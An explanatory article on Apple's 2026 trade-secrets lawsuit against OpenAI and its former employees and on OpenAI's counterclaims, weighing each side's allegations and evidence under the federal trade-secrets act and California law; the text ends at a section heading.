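# The 2026 Apple–OpenAI trade-secrets lawsuit: consequences for ChatGPT on iPhone and for OpenAI's hardware

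## How did Apple and OpenAI become both partners and opponents?

On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Apple alleges that OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees stole trade secrets about how Apple designs and builds its devices. OpenAI denies this and filed counterclaims on November 27, 2026, accusing Apple of taking OpenAI's secrets and pressing suppliers not to work with OpenAI. No court has yet decided whether either side's allegations are true.

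Apple and OpenAI are still business partners, because Apple's software can pass a user's request to ChatGPT. The lawsuit concerns hardware instead, but both it and the partnership have their origins in the first half of 2024.

### From partnership to lawsuit

Apple and OpenAI announced their partnership on June 10, 2024, at Apple's annual developer conference. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would be able to send questions to ChatGPT with the user's permission (OpenAI, 2024), and Apple's writing tools would also use ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in the audience. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, called OpenAI the "pioneer and market leader" in AI, according to *Apple Suing OpenAI, Two Former Employees for Trade Secrets Theft* (Gurman, 2026).

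By then OpenAI was already working on hardware ideas with Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer. Altman and Ive (2025) write in *A letter from Sam & Jony* that this work began in 2023 and that about a year later it needed its own company, and Ive founded io with Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan. Hankey was also a veteran of Apple's design group, and Tan had led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch before leaving Apple in 2024. Gurman notes that Apple's partnership with OpenAI never included an agreement to develop devices together.

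Accounts differ on what io was in its first year. The letter presents it as Ive's company, which OpenAI later bought. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's "dedicated hardware vehicle" from the beginning. The difference could affect whether a court holds OpenAI responsible for what io did before the purchase.

OpenAI announced that purchase, priced at about $6.5 billion, on May 21, 2025. *OpenAI's hiring of legendary former Apple design boss Jony Ive* (Kopytoff, Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025) reports that it was OpenAI's largest acquisition up to then and that investors valued the company at $300 billion at the time. Apple's shares fell by more than 2.5% after the news. The io team formally joined OpenAI on July 9, 2025, and Tan became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Ive and his design firm, LoveFrom, stayed independent but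 took on design work across OpenAI.

Many other Apple employees also moved to OpenAI. Apple says "over four hundred" of its former employees were working there in July 2026. OpenAI gives a similar figure in its counterclaims, saying that 400 people have left Apple to work for it, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). These figures are for OpenAI as a whole. For the hardware division, Apple says in its complaint only that "scores" of its engineers joined in the months after the io deal. According to Gurman, the executive in charge of Apple's smart glasses also left in June 2026.

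The software partnership was weakening over the same period. On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google (2026) announced that Google's Gemini models would form the basis of Apple's next AI models, including those behind a more personalized Siri. In May, The Star's *OpenAI considers legal action against Apple in strained relationship* (2026) reported that OpenAI was weighing legal action over how Apple had integrated ChatGPT. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI had not seen the benefits it expected from the deal and was considering sending Apple a notice of breach of contract.

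About two months before Apple sued, OpenAI was considering a legal fight with Apple over the integration agreement, the contract that governs ChatGPT's place in Apple's software. Apple's suit instead concerns hardware secrets, and Apple states in a footnote to the complaint that the integration agreement "is not at issue here".

In February 2026, Apple's outside lawyers first wrote to OpenAI about former Apple staff. The two companies give conflicting accounts of that exchange, which did not resolve the dispute. Apple filed suit on Friday, July 10. Some reports, including CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026), date the filing to June, but the court's stamp on the complaint reads 07/10/26.

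OpenAI replied publicly on August 3 in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), writing of Apple's trade secrets that "we do not have, nor want, any". Three days later it linked to its motion asking the court to dismiss the case. OpenAI filed its counterclaims on November 27 (Business Quarter, *OpenAI countersues Apple over trade secrets*, 2026).

### The parties

Apple sued five defendants. Two of them, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, make up what most people mean by "OpenAI". OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit formerly called OpenAI, Inc. OpenAI Group PBC is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose.

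The third defendant is io Products, LLC. Apple alleges that io is an "alter ego" of OpenAI, a legal term for a company that is separate from its owner only on paper, so that a court may treat the two as one. Apple points out that they share a San Francisco address and that io's chief executive has been an OpenAI employee since 2023. It also alleges that OpenAI controlled io's hiring and choice of suppliers. Apple named io separately because, it argues, io could set up another shell company and keep using the secrets unless a judgment binds io itself.

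The other two defendants are individuals:

- **Tang Yew Tan** worked at Apple for more than 24 years, most recently as vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. Tan is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer.
- **Chang Liu** worked at Apple for more than eight years as a senior system electrical engineer on the iPhone. Liu left on January 22, 2026 to join OpenAI's technical staff.

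Unlike Tan, Liu has an employment contract with Apple that requires disputes to go to arbitration, a private process outside the courts. The contract makes an exception for preliminary injunctions, which restrain a party while a case is pending. Apple says it included Liu in the lawsuit so it could seek one against all the defendants together.

Jony Ive and Evans Hankey are not defendants. Ive leads OpenAI's device work, according to Axios' *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets*. The complaint refers to "other former senior Apple executives" who founded io with Tan, but makes no claims against them.

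### What counts as a trade secret

Apple brings six claims. Four, one each against Liu, Tan, OpenAI and io, allege violations of the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), the 2016 federal law that lets trade-secret owners sue in federal court. The other two allege that Liu and Tan broke the Intellectual Property Agreement (IPA), the confidentiality contract that Apple employees sign.

GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines a trade secret as almost any business or technical information, including designs, prototypes and manufacturing processes, that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

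Misappropriation takes two main forms. One is acquiring a trade secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. The other is using or disclosing a secret without the owner's consent, for instance after learning it under a duty of confidentiality. "Improper means" include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. They do not include reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) or arriving at the same idea independently.

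Suppose a phone maker spends two years finding the oven temperature and curing time that let a glue bond glass to metal without clouding. It keeps the recipe in a restricted folder. An engineer emails the file to a personal account, joins a rival and uses it to set up the rival's ovens. The engineer has misappropriated a trade secret, and so has the rival if it knew or should have known where the recipe came from. If the rival had bought the phone and found the same settings through its own experiments, it would have done nothing wrong. If the phone maker had published the recipe, it would no longer be a trade secret.

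The same example shows roughly what an engineer may take to a new job. Engineers may take general skills, such as how to test adhesives, read a failure report or run a project with a factory, but not the recipe file, sample parts from the lab or the confidential specifications of an unreleased phone. Apple's IPA forbids departing employees to take any documents or materials that contain what it calls Proprietary Information, or to use or disclose such information after they leave.

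Trade-secret claims are harder to litigate when they involve what an engineer remembers than when they involve files or parts, which leave a clearer trail. The DTSA protects information "whether or how stored", so an engineer who takes no files but remembers a secret oven temperature still may not use it for a rival. Yet nobody can leave behind everything they learned in 24 years. Apple's list of trade secrets even includes what it calls "negative know-how", or knowledge of which approaches it tried and rejected. An engineer who watched a battery design fail at Apple is unlikely to propose it at OpenAI, and it seems difficult to say whether that engineer is using a secret or just experience.

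Apple also argues, as a fallback, that anything that fails the statutory test for a trade secret is still confidential information under the IPA. However, a California confidentiality agreement is too broad if it treats general industry knowledge or skills as confidential, according to Terms.Law's guide for employees, *Noncompete Nonsolicit NDA Challenge Letters* (2025). The fallback also does not apply directly to OpenAI, because the two contract claims are against Liu and Tan alone.

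### Why OpenAI could hire 400 people from Apple

California does not enforce non-compete agreements, which bar an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. In much of the rest of the United States, Apple could have asked its engineers to sign them. Most states enforce these agreements if the period and the geographical area are reasonable, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

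The rule is in section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). With a few exceptions, a contract is void to the extent that it restrains anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. In 2008 the California Supreme Court applied the section to employee non-competes in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*. The legislature wrote the court's broad reading into the statute, effective January 1, 2024, so a non-compete in an employment contract is now void however narrowly the employer drafts it, unless a statutory exception applies.

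According to the text on GovInfo, an injunction under the DTSA may not prevent a person from taking a job or conflict with a state law like California's. A court may place conditions on the job, but only based on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person ...". Apple therefore cannot use the Act to keep its engineers from working for OpenAI just because they know a great deal about the iPhone.

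Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, made the same distinction on the day Apple sued. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), he said the suit could become "a very big case". He said that hiring hundreds of Apple employees is not illegal in California, but that if the employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, "that is a problem for OpenAI".

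None of the six claims in Apple's complaint is about hiring as such. Apple mentions the 400 employees mainly to explain how so much of its knowledge ended up inside OpenAI. But "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret include inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy, so a company that may lawfully hire a rival's engineer may still break the law by asking that engineer for the rival's secrets at the interview. Apple alleges that OpenAI did this repeatedly.

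## What does Apple accuse OpenAI of, and how does OpenAI answer?

In its complaint, Apple alleges that its secrets reached OpenAI through files that former employees took, through job interviews with people who still worked at Apple, and through Apple's suppliers. It also alleges that OpenAI advised new hires on how to leave Apple without attracting attention. OpenAI denies having or wanting any of Apple's secrets. It says that its interviews followed normal practice, that Apple's own staff asked Chang Liu for help after he left Apple, and that Apple failed to protect its information.

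Most of Apple's evidence comes from its own systems and from messages that former employees left on Apple-issued laptops. Apple says it has "virtually no visibility" into what happened inside OpenAI, so its evidence is much stronger on how information left Apple than on what OpenAI did with it.

| Apple's allegation | Evidence Apple describes | What it would show, if true |
|---|---|---|
| Liu downloaded confidential files after joining OpenAI | Quoted messages, server logs and a forensic expert's declaration | An OpenAI employee acquired Apple's files |
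| Interviewers asked candidates for Apple parts and details of secret projects | Quoted messages and interview instructions | OpenAI asked for information that may have been secret |
| An Apple partner carried out a secret metal-finishing process for OpenAI | No quoted messages or records | OpenAI used an Apple secret |
| OpenAI advised new hires on avoiding Apple's exit checks | Quoted messages and an internal Apple document | OpenAI staff helped to hide what new hires took |

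### The secrets Apple claims

Apple groups its trade secrets into five categories:

- hardware engineering and product design, including circuit designs, power management, and the designs and schedules of unreleased products
- manufacturing and industrial design, including custom machinery, metal alloys and metal-finishing techniques
- component technologies that Apple develops with suppliers, such as batteries, displays and power chips
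- testing and development methods, including test data, failure analyses and records of rejected approaches
- supply chain and business operations, including supplier contracts, staff assignments and the knowledge of how all these parts fit together

This list covers almost everything Apple does to design and make a device, and OpenAI's lawyers have attacked it as too vague. They did so most fully in a brief of August 26 (date from iClarified's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice*, 2026). They argued that Apple must show, for the same information and the same defendant, what the secret is, why the law protects it, and how that defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI renews push to get Apple's trade secret theft lawsuit tossed*, they said Apple had never shown all three for any secret.

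Apple says it does not have to identify each secret in detail yet. According to MacRumors (2026), it cites *Quintara*, a 2025 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and argues that a detailed public description would reveal the secrets. That seems fair this early in the case. But OpenAI can hardly defend itself against a category as wide as "supply chain operations", and Apple will eventually have to name particular secrets. Only a few of its allegations are specific enough to suggest what those might be.

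Apple's four DTSA claims all rely on the same five categories. In nearly identical claims against OpenAI and io, Apple alleges that each company extracted secrets through interviews, approached suppliers with inside information and induced partners to break their confidentiality obligations. The two contract claims are narrower. Apple says Liu broke his IPA by keeping a laptop, downloading files after he left and telling a colleague to copy others. It says Tan broke his by using Apple's information in interviews, telling candidates to bring Apple work to them, and keeping confidential material for a competitor's benefit.

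### Files taken by former employees

Apple's most detailed allegations concern Liu, the iPhone engineer who left for OpenAI in January 2026. Apple says he kept at least one work laptop and did not respond when it tried to arrange an exit interview. Within hours of leaving, he allegedly told a colleague still at Apple, "I still have another computer". That colleague joined OpenAI in April and is not a defendant.

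Apple says that on or around February 9, Liu discovered he could still open its network storage, the cloud system where it keeps engineering files. A bug in how the system checked users' identities had left his access open. "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," he allegedly wrote to the colleague, who replied, "I'm ready."

Apple alleges that Liu then downloaded dozens of files over several weeks while he was developing hardware for OpenAI. One was a compilation of more than a thousand pages, and another was a presentation on how Apple makes and tests main logic boards, the central circuit boards in its devices, including which machines can diagnose which faults. The presentation could save a new hardware company much trial and error.

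Apple gave more detail in August, when it asked for a preliminary injunction. It said Liu had downloaded a total of 37 documents on five occasions, the last on April 27, according to Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple's Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Apple supported this with a partly redacted declaration from a digital forensics specialist.

Apple also says the colleague gave Liu regular updates on confidential projects while she was still at Apple. Liu allegedly told her which secret material to study for her OpenAI interview and how to copy files "to avoid trouble with the security team". He also suggested moving their conversations to a separate messaging app.

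OpenAI's main answer is that people at Apple asked Liu for help. In an August 3 post, OpenAI published messages between Liu and Apple employees from January 22 to March 5. In the earliest ones, an Apple employee copies work files from Liu's iCloud account, with Liu's agreement, so that his old team can keep using them. The employee later asks Liu technical questions about Apple's plans, and Liu answers. On March 5, Liu tells his former colleagues where to find a power diagram in a shared team folder. One person calls the exchange "highly irregular" and asks to leave the thread.

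OpenAI also argues that former employees often keep "residual access" to Apple's files because Apple does not cut it off properly. In its motion to dismiss, filed on August 5, it said such employees were "not aware of their latent access", according to Axios' *OpenAI moves to dismiss Apple's trade secret lawsuit* (2026).

The messages indicate that Liu's former team kept asking him about Apple's work for six weeks after he left, and that at least one person there was relaxed about it. But Daring Fireball points out that none of the published messages explains why Liu would have downloaded the files central to Apple's motion, which Apple says came from third-party cloud storage, not iCloud. The messages also end more than seven weeks before the last download Apple alleges. If the February 9 message is genuine, Liu knew about his access from at least that date.

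In the March 5 message, Liu refers to "our team box folder", and Daring Fireball believes that Apple's third-party storage provider is Box. Liu may therefore have been discussing the same storage system at an Apple employee's request, which might explain why he looked something up there. It is much harder to explain 37 downloads this way, and in the message he only tells his former colleagues where to look. In their brief against dismissal, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple hits back at OpenAI's bid to dismiss lawsuit*, Apple's lawyers wrote that a manager's question about handing over work "is not authorization to raid Apple's confidential repository".

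Even if Apple proves that Liu took the files, it must still connect them to OpenAI. In June 2026 a federal judge in the same district dismissed a similar suit against OpenAI by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Apple alleges that Liu downloaded files while already working on OpenAI's hardware, which would tie the files fairly closely to OpenAI, but its complaint quotes no message in which Liu's managers at OpenAI ask for the files or receive them.

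Apple's complaint also alleges, without naming them, that employees other than Liu emailed confidential information to their personal accounts as they left for OpenAI. In August, Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI called these "vague accusations about other former employees".

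### Interviews and "actual parts"

Apple alleges that OpenAI used job interviews to collect secrets from people who still worked at Apple. It says Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, asked a candidate about an unannounced Apple product by its internal code name, saying, "What's the plan[?]" Apple also quotes a message in which he allegedly told a candidate to "bring some parts [she] worked on". The parts included batteries, main logic boards and shields (metal covers that block electrical interference).

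Apple says such requests were routine. OpenAI allegedly told candidates to prepare a "Technical Deep Dive" with slides, bring design files and prototypes from recent work, and explain how they chose components and suppliers. Interviewers asked for "actual parts" to use in "show and tell" sessions. One candidate wrote that he was "surprised people have brought" parts and had not known employees could take them out of the office.

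Apple also says that a candidate took screenshots and downloaded files about a secret project in the hours before an interview with Tan, and that Tan then asked about the project.

OpenAI says that Tan followed normal industry recruiting practice, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Asks Judge to Dismiss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). It also says Tan has always told the team that it does not want, and must not use, other companies' confidential information. In court, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the parts were consumer products that anyone could obtain. They submitted a website listing Apple's code names, presumably to show that people can learn the names without inside information. Apple objected that the judge could not consider such material in deciding whether to dismiss the case, MacRumors reports.

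OpenAI's argument about normal practice has already worked once, in the xAI case. Judge Rita Lin treated asking a new hire about past work as a routine part of hiring and held that it does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Apple alleges that OpenAI asked about an unannounced product and requested physical components, which is harder to describe as routine.

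A lot depends on which parts, if any, candidates brought to interviews. Studying the battery of an iPhone already on sale is lawful reverse engineering, but a battery from an unreleased phone is different. Apple's lawyers say the requests concerned internal components from confidential work, and that nobody needs a "show and tell" for products already on sale. But in the complaint, Apple does not identify any part that a candidate brought to an interview, or the product it came from.

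The quoted messages are therefore good evidence that OpenAI asked for Apple parts, but only indirect evidence that it learned a secret from those parts. The candidate's surprise suggests that other people had brought parts, although the candidate was describing what others did. OpenAI's lawyers emphasized this gap in their August 26 brief, writing that in Apple's account a request for parts "becomes assumed receipt of confidential information", 9to5Mac reports. They made the same argument about the candidate who downloaded files before an interview, since Apple does not quote anything that the candidate then told Tan.

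### The metal-finishing process

The allegation that matters most for OpenAI's devices concerns an unnamed company that does industrial design work for Apple. Apple says it spent many years developing multi-step metal-finishing techniques, which give its products their look and feel. The company does some of this work under agreements that forbid it to do the same confidential work for others. It must also reserve certain facilities for Apple.

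Apple alleges that OpenAI, directly or through io, had the partner carry out the secret process for OpenAI and obtained products made with it. According to Apple, OpenAI and its associates misled the partner into believing that Apple had given permission. Apple also alleges that Tan and other former Apple executives knew about the restrictions.

This would be serious if true, because misrepresentation is one of the "improper means" in the DTSA, and OpenAI would have not only learned a secret but had something made with it. But Apple offers less support for this claim than for its claims about Liu. It quotes no messages, gives no date and does not say who misled the partner. Apple may well have the partner's own account, since it is hard to see how else it would know what the partner believed, but the complaint does not say so.

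OpenAI has said little in public about the allegation. It did not mention it in its August 3 post, according to BGR's *OpenAI Fires Back At Apple Over Trade Secret Lawsuit*. In court, OpenAI's lawyers questioned whether all of Apple's "supplier relationships" are confidential, and argued that Apple had not adequately alleged misappropriation by OpenAI or io. They also wrote that OpenAI is building something "entirely new and different from anything at Apple", according to KSL. That does not settle the allegation, because a new kind of device could still have a metal case with Apple's finish.

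OpenAI could defend itself more directly by showing that the partner used a different process, that other companies in the industry already knew the technique, or that the partner had developed it and was free to sell it. Each defense would require technical evidence about the process, which is not public.

Apple makes a similar but weaker allegation about a supplier whose work for it includes power and batteries. It says OpenAI used Apple's internal terminology when approaching the supplier and asked questions that only an insider would know to ask about confidential components. Apple does not say that the supplier answered. It also notes that OpenAI has engaged Foxconn, Luxshare and Goertek, which all work for Apple, but it does not claim that sharing suppliers is illegal.

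### Advice on leaving Apple

Apple also says OpenAI helped new hires avoid the checks Apple carries out when people leave. This allegation centers on an internal Apple document marked "Need to Know", which tells managers how to handle departures and describes the security steps. Apple says Tan kept or obtained the document after leaving, and that OpenAI shared it with recruits before they told Apple they were going. OpenAI staff allegedly called it "a checklist that Tang put together".

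Apple also quotes messages about leaving Apple. OpenAI allegedly advised recruits not to name their next employer and told them how to avoid the "dreaded walk out", in which Apple makes a departing employee leave immediately. An employee who avoids this can normally keep working, and using Apple's systems, for another two weeks. Apple says recruits were also told that they "won't sign anything at the exit interview" and that they should tell OpenAI "asap" if Apple asked them to sign something.

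OpenAI says Tan kept the document to help new hires comply with Apple's security procedures, according to 9to5Mac. That explanation is plausible for a checklist on returning equipment. It fits less well with the advice about the walkout and signing nothing, if Apple has quoted those messages fairly. But people can have ordinary reasons to want two more weeks of pay, or to be wary of signing a legal document on their last day.

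This advice helps Apple mainly as evidence of what OpenAI knew, since none of it shows that a secret reached OpenAI. The exit document refers to employees' duties under the IPA, and Apple argues that anyone who had read it could not claim ignorance of those duties. Having the document may also count against Tan personally, because his IPA forbade him to take confidential documents with him, whether or not they contained trade secrets.

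### Has OpenAI used Apple's secrets?

Improper acquisition alone violates the DTSA, so Apple could win on Liu's downloads without showing that they influenced any OpenAI product. But whether OpenAI used the downloaded material matters more for its hardware plans, because a court has less reason to interfere with a device that contains nothing of Apple's.

Throughout the complaint, Apple alleges that OpenAI has been "deploying" Apple's knowledge in its hardware development, its dealings with suppliers and its hiring. But apart from the metal-finishing process, Apple gives no example of an OpenAI component or design based on an Apple secret. It infers that OpenAI used its secrets because OpenAI hired people with valuable knowledge, asked them about it, and is now building hardware. In its August motion, Apple described the danger as partly in the future, warning of what would happen if its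 secrets "get embedded" in OpenAI's products, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI says it has no Apple secrets to embed. Daring Fireball noticed that by August the company had gone from saying it had no interest in Apple's secrets to saying it did not have them. That is hard for a large company to know, because if Liu did download the files, copies could be on his devices or in his accounts without his managers' knowledge.

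The two companies discussed searching for such copies in July. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI accepted Apple's demands that it stop any use of Apple's confidential information and preserve evidence, but the companies could not agree on forensic inspections or a search of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's lawyer, Patrick Curran, told Apple that it first had to identify its trade secrets, because nobody could design a search around a phrase as general as "Apple confidential information". He also objected to sending questionnaires to hundreds of employees with no known connection to the case.

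Curran's objection is reasonable for the wider search but less convincing for the 37 files, which Apple should be able to list by name. In October the judge ordered OpenAI to produce some documents early, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. Those documents could provide the first direct evidence of whether anyone at OpenAI used Apple's files.

### Did OpenAI ignore a warning?

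Apple says it wrote to OpenAI about its concerns in February 2026 and that OpenAI never responded. OpenAI says Apple's lawyers emailed the wrong person after confusing two Asian surnames. The emails OpenAI published on August 3 show that Apple's lawyers did make a mistake, but a smaller one than OpenAI's account suggests.

On February 23, Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, emailed OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, with a subject line about former Apple employees at OpenAI keeping confidential information. Gross attached a letter and asked when Chang was free to discuss it. Thirteen minutes later, he mistakenly sent Chang a second email, thanking him for a phone call. The email was meant for a former Apple employee who had just called Gross.

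Chang wrote to Apple's in-house lawyers that evening, saying Gross was lying about the call and asking whether he really represented Apple. Gross explained the error and apologized the next day. On February 25 an in-house lawyer at Apple confirmed that Gross's firm represented the company and told Chang to send it any further questions. OpenAI's post contains no later reply from Chang.

So Gross's request for a discussion did reach the right person, as Daring Fireball also points out, but it is less certain which letter came with it. The attachments OpenAI lists under the 5:53 email include a letter with the former employee's surname in its file name. Gross may have attached the wrong letter, or OpenAI may have listed the attachments under the wrong email.

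OpenAI also says Apple told it they were "resolving any issues". In Gross's email, those words refer to the former employee, who had offered to cooperate with Apple, and Gross did not say that Apple's concerns about OpenAI were over.

OpenAI has a better point when it says Apple did not raise the lawsuit's specific allegations at the time. By Apple's own account, its investigation was at an early stage, and the letter expressed a general concern that its information might be reaching OpenAI. Apple could not have complained in February about files that Liu allegedly downloaded in March and April. OpenAI says it heard nothing more from Apple for five months.

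The exchange could still matter in court, because a company's liability depends partly on what it knew or had reason to know. OpenAI's general counsel knew from February 23 that Apple suspected former employees of keeping confidential information. Apple says Liu kept downloading files for another two months. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI tried to check during that time what its new hires had brought with them.

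### Did Apple protect its information?

OpenAI argues that Apple did not take the reasonable measures that trade-secret law requires. It says Apple encouraged employees to use personal iCloud accounts for work, which mixed company files with private ones, and then failed to cut off access when people left. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants Apple's trade-secrets case thrown out* describes this as OpenAI's alternative explanation for how former employees left with Apple's information. In an August 31 filing, OpenAI called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making", according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026).

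Apple says it takes many precautions to protect confidential information. Employees sign the IPA and take a yearly course that covers confidentiality. Apple gives staff access only to the projects they work on, uses code names and restricts entry to its buildings. Suppliers must sign confidentiality agreements and keep track of confidential materials, including scrap. When people leave, Apple reminds them of their duties, collects their devices and disables their access to network storage.

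That last precaution failed with Liu. If Apple's dates are right, he could still download files more than three months after his last day. Apple blames a rare and previously unknown bug, which it says it fixed quickly after finding it. It says its server logs show that the bug affected only a few other users, none of whom appears to have taken confidential files. OpenAI says such leftover access is a common problem at Apple.

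The law requires only reasonable measures to protect secrets, so Apple probably would not lose trade-secret protection over a single bug it didn't know about. Apple's position would be weaker if many former employees had kept access and Apple had known about it. Apple's logs and its records of past departures should show which account is closer to the truth.

OpenAI's argument also applies much more to some of the alleged secrets than to others. The use of personal iCloud accounts could weaken Apple's claim to files that it allowed employees to keep there. It has little bearing on files in Apple's network storage, and none on a metal-finishing process that a partner carried out under a confidentiality agreement. To challenge Apple's claims to those, OpenAI would have to find fault with the login system or with how Apple enforced its agreements.

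Apple's lawyers told the court that OpenAI's criticisms of Apple's security were "not credible", 9to5Mac reports. OpenAI has since made the same criticisms part of its own case. In its November counterclaims, it alleges that Apple sets departing employees up to be accused of theft, according to CBS News.

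## What does OpenAI accuse Apple of, and how does Apple answer?

OpenAI makes three main accusations in its counterclaims of November 27, 2026. It alleges that Apple obtained OpenAI's hardware plans through an employee who left OpenAI and returned to Apple, that Apple pressed shared suppliers not to work on OpenAI's devices, and that Apple traps departing staff by mixing their work with their personal accounts. Apple denies using the employee to get OpenAI's information or trying to suppress competition. It calls the counterclaims "a transparent attempt to distract from the substance of Apple's lawsuit", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

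The accusation about the employee could damage Apple the most, because OpenAI says he presented its plans to senior Apple staff at Apple's request. The supplier accusation depends heavily on what the suppliers' contracts with Apple allow. The accusation about personal accounts is mostly a defense against Apple's lawsuit.

### What OpenAI filed

OpenAI's 81-page filing contains 12 counterclaims, according to *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud* (Pritchard, 2026). Counterclaims are a defendant's claims against the plaintiff in the same case, so both companies' accusations are now before the same judge. OpenAI's counterclaims allege trade-secret theft under federal law, interference with contracts, and unfair competition under California law (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets*).

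OpenAI accuses Apple of "unlawful, tortious, and unfair business practices", as quoted in Crosswire News' *OpenAI Files Counterclaims Against Apple in Trade Secrets Fight* (2026). "Tortious" means wrongful under civil law, such as interfering with someone else's contract. "Unlawful" and "unfair" are terms from California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a company sue over a rival's business practice that breaks another law or seriously threatens competition.

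On the day of the filing, Inquisitr reported that the damages and other remedies OpenAI wanted were not yet known. The DTSA allows damages and injunctions, and a company that wins an interference claim can recover damages. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a company can get an injunction and sometimes the return of its money, but not damages. OpenAI's unfair-competition claims could therefore force Apple to change its practices without costing it much directly.

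OpenAI withdrew its motion to dismiss Apple's case on the same day, without giving a reason, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft*. Apple's claims therefore go forward without a ruling on the motion's argument that Apple's trade secrets were too vague. OpenAI can make that argument again later, but it has become awkward because OpenAI now has to identify trade secrets of its own.

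### The employee who returned to Apple

OpenAI first told the court about this employee on October 14, alleging that he had taken confidential files about an unreleased product and given the information to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. It asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims. OpenAI said he had sent more than 100 files to personal accounts, including device images, engineering data and supplier information, Inquisitr reports.

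Apple replied that its own investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information. It said it had asked for more specific details and would work with OpenAI to investigate. It also complained that OpenAI had gone to the court without telling Apple first, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026).

OpenAI's notice came one day after the judge ordered the company to give Apple documents about its interviews with Apple candidates. The timing is consistent with Apple's view that OpenAI is trying to distract from Apple's lawsuit, but it is little help in judging whether OpenAI's allegation is true.

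In the November filing, OpenAI adds that the man, who had worked at Apple before, spent six months at OpenAI, left in June 2026 and went back to Apple. While at OpenAI, he had access to details of a new device and to the company's roadmap for future hardware. He allegedly sent "dozens of OpenAI documents" about a prototype to his personal phone numbers. In July, according to OpenAI, he presented its plans to senior Apple staff "at Apple's request", Gulf News reports.

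It is unclear how the "dozens" of documents relate to the "more than 100" files in the October notice. *OpenAI countersues Apple, accusing it of pressuring suppliers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI repeats the larger figure in its counterclaims. Both numbers could be right if only some of the files concerned the prototype, or if he sent only some of them to his phone numbers.

OpenAI also suggests that "stealing those documents may have been his reason for joining OpenAI". It bases this on the timing, which is weak evidence because someone who simply disliked the job might also leave after six months. OpenAI does not need to prove his motive to win. It would matter much more if Apple had sent him, but in that passage OpenAI discusses only his own reasons.

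To win under the DTSA, OpenAI must first show that the information was a trade secret. The design of an unreleased device and a hardware roadmap should easily meet the test of economic value. OpenAI must also show that it took reasonable measures to protect this information. OpenAI says Apple was careless with its files, and Apple can argue the same about OpenAI. By OpenAI's own account, an employee was able to send himself more than 100 OpenAI files, and OpenAI did not report this to the court until about four months after he left.

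OpenAI must then show that Apple took part in the alleged theft, or that Apple later acquired, used or disclosed the information when it knew or had reason to know where it came from. The man allegedly copied the files while he worked for OpenAI, so Apple would not be responsible for the copying just because it later rehired him.

The alleged presentation could supply that connection. By July he was an Apple employee, and his audience was allegedly senior Apple staff. If they asked someone who had just left a rival to describe its unreleased products, they would struggle to claim they had no reason to suspect the information was confidential. Whether he showed them any files would matter little, because the DTSA also protects secrets that a person remembers.

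That also limits Apple's October answer, because a search of Apple's systems might find nothing if the files were on his own phone or if he gave the presentation from memory. In November, Apple went further and denied using him to get OpenAI's confidential information at all. But as reported, Apple did not say in either answer whether the July presentation took place. If it did, Apple could still defend itself by showing that he described only general impressions or facts that were already public.

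The xAI case could also help Apple, as it helped OpenAI, because the judge viewed asking new hires about past work as routine. However, a presentation to senior staff about a rival's future products seems far from a routine question.

Neither Gulf News nor Faisal reports how OpenAI learned of the presentation. OpenAI presumably knows no more about what happens inside Apple than Apple knows about what happens inside OpenAI. But if the meeting took place, there should be calendar entries, slides or people who remember it, and OpenAI can seek that evidence as the case proceeds.

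Apple has strong evidence that Chang Liu downloaded files, but weak evidence that OpenAI asked for them. OpenAI accuses Apple of making that kind of request, though the public has so far seen little of OpenAI's evidence.

### Pressure on suppliers

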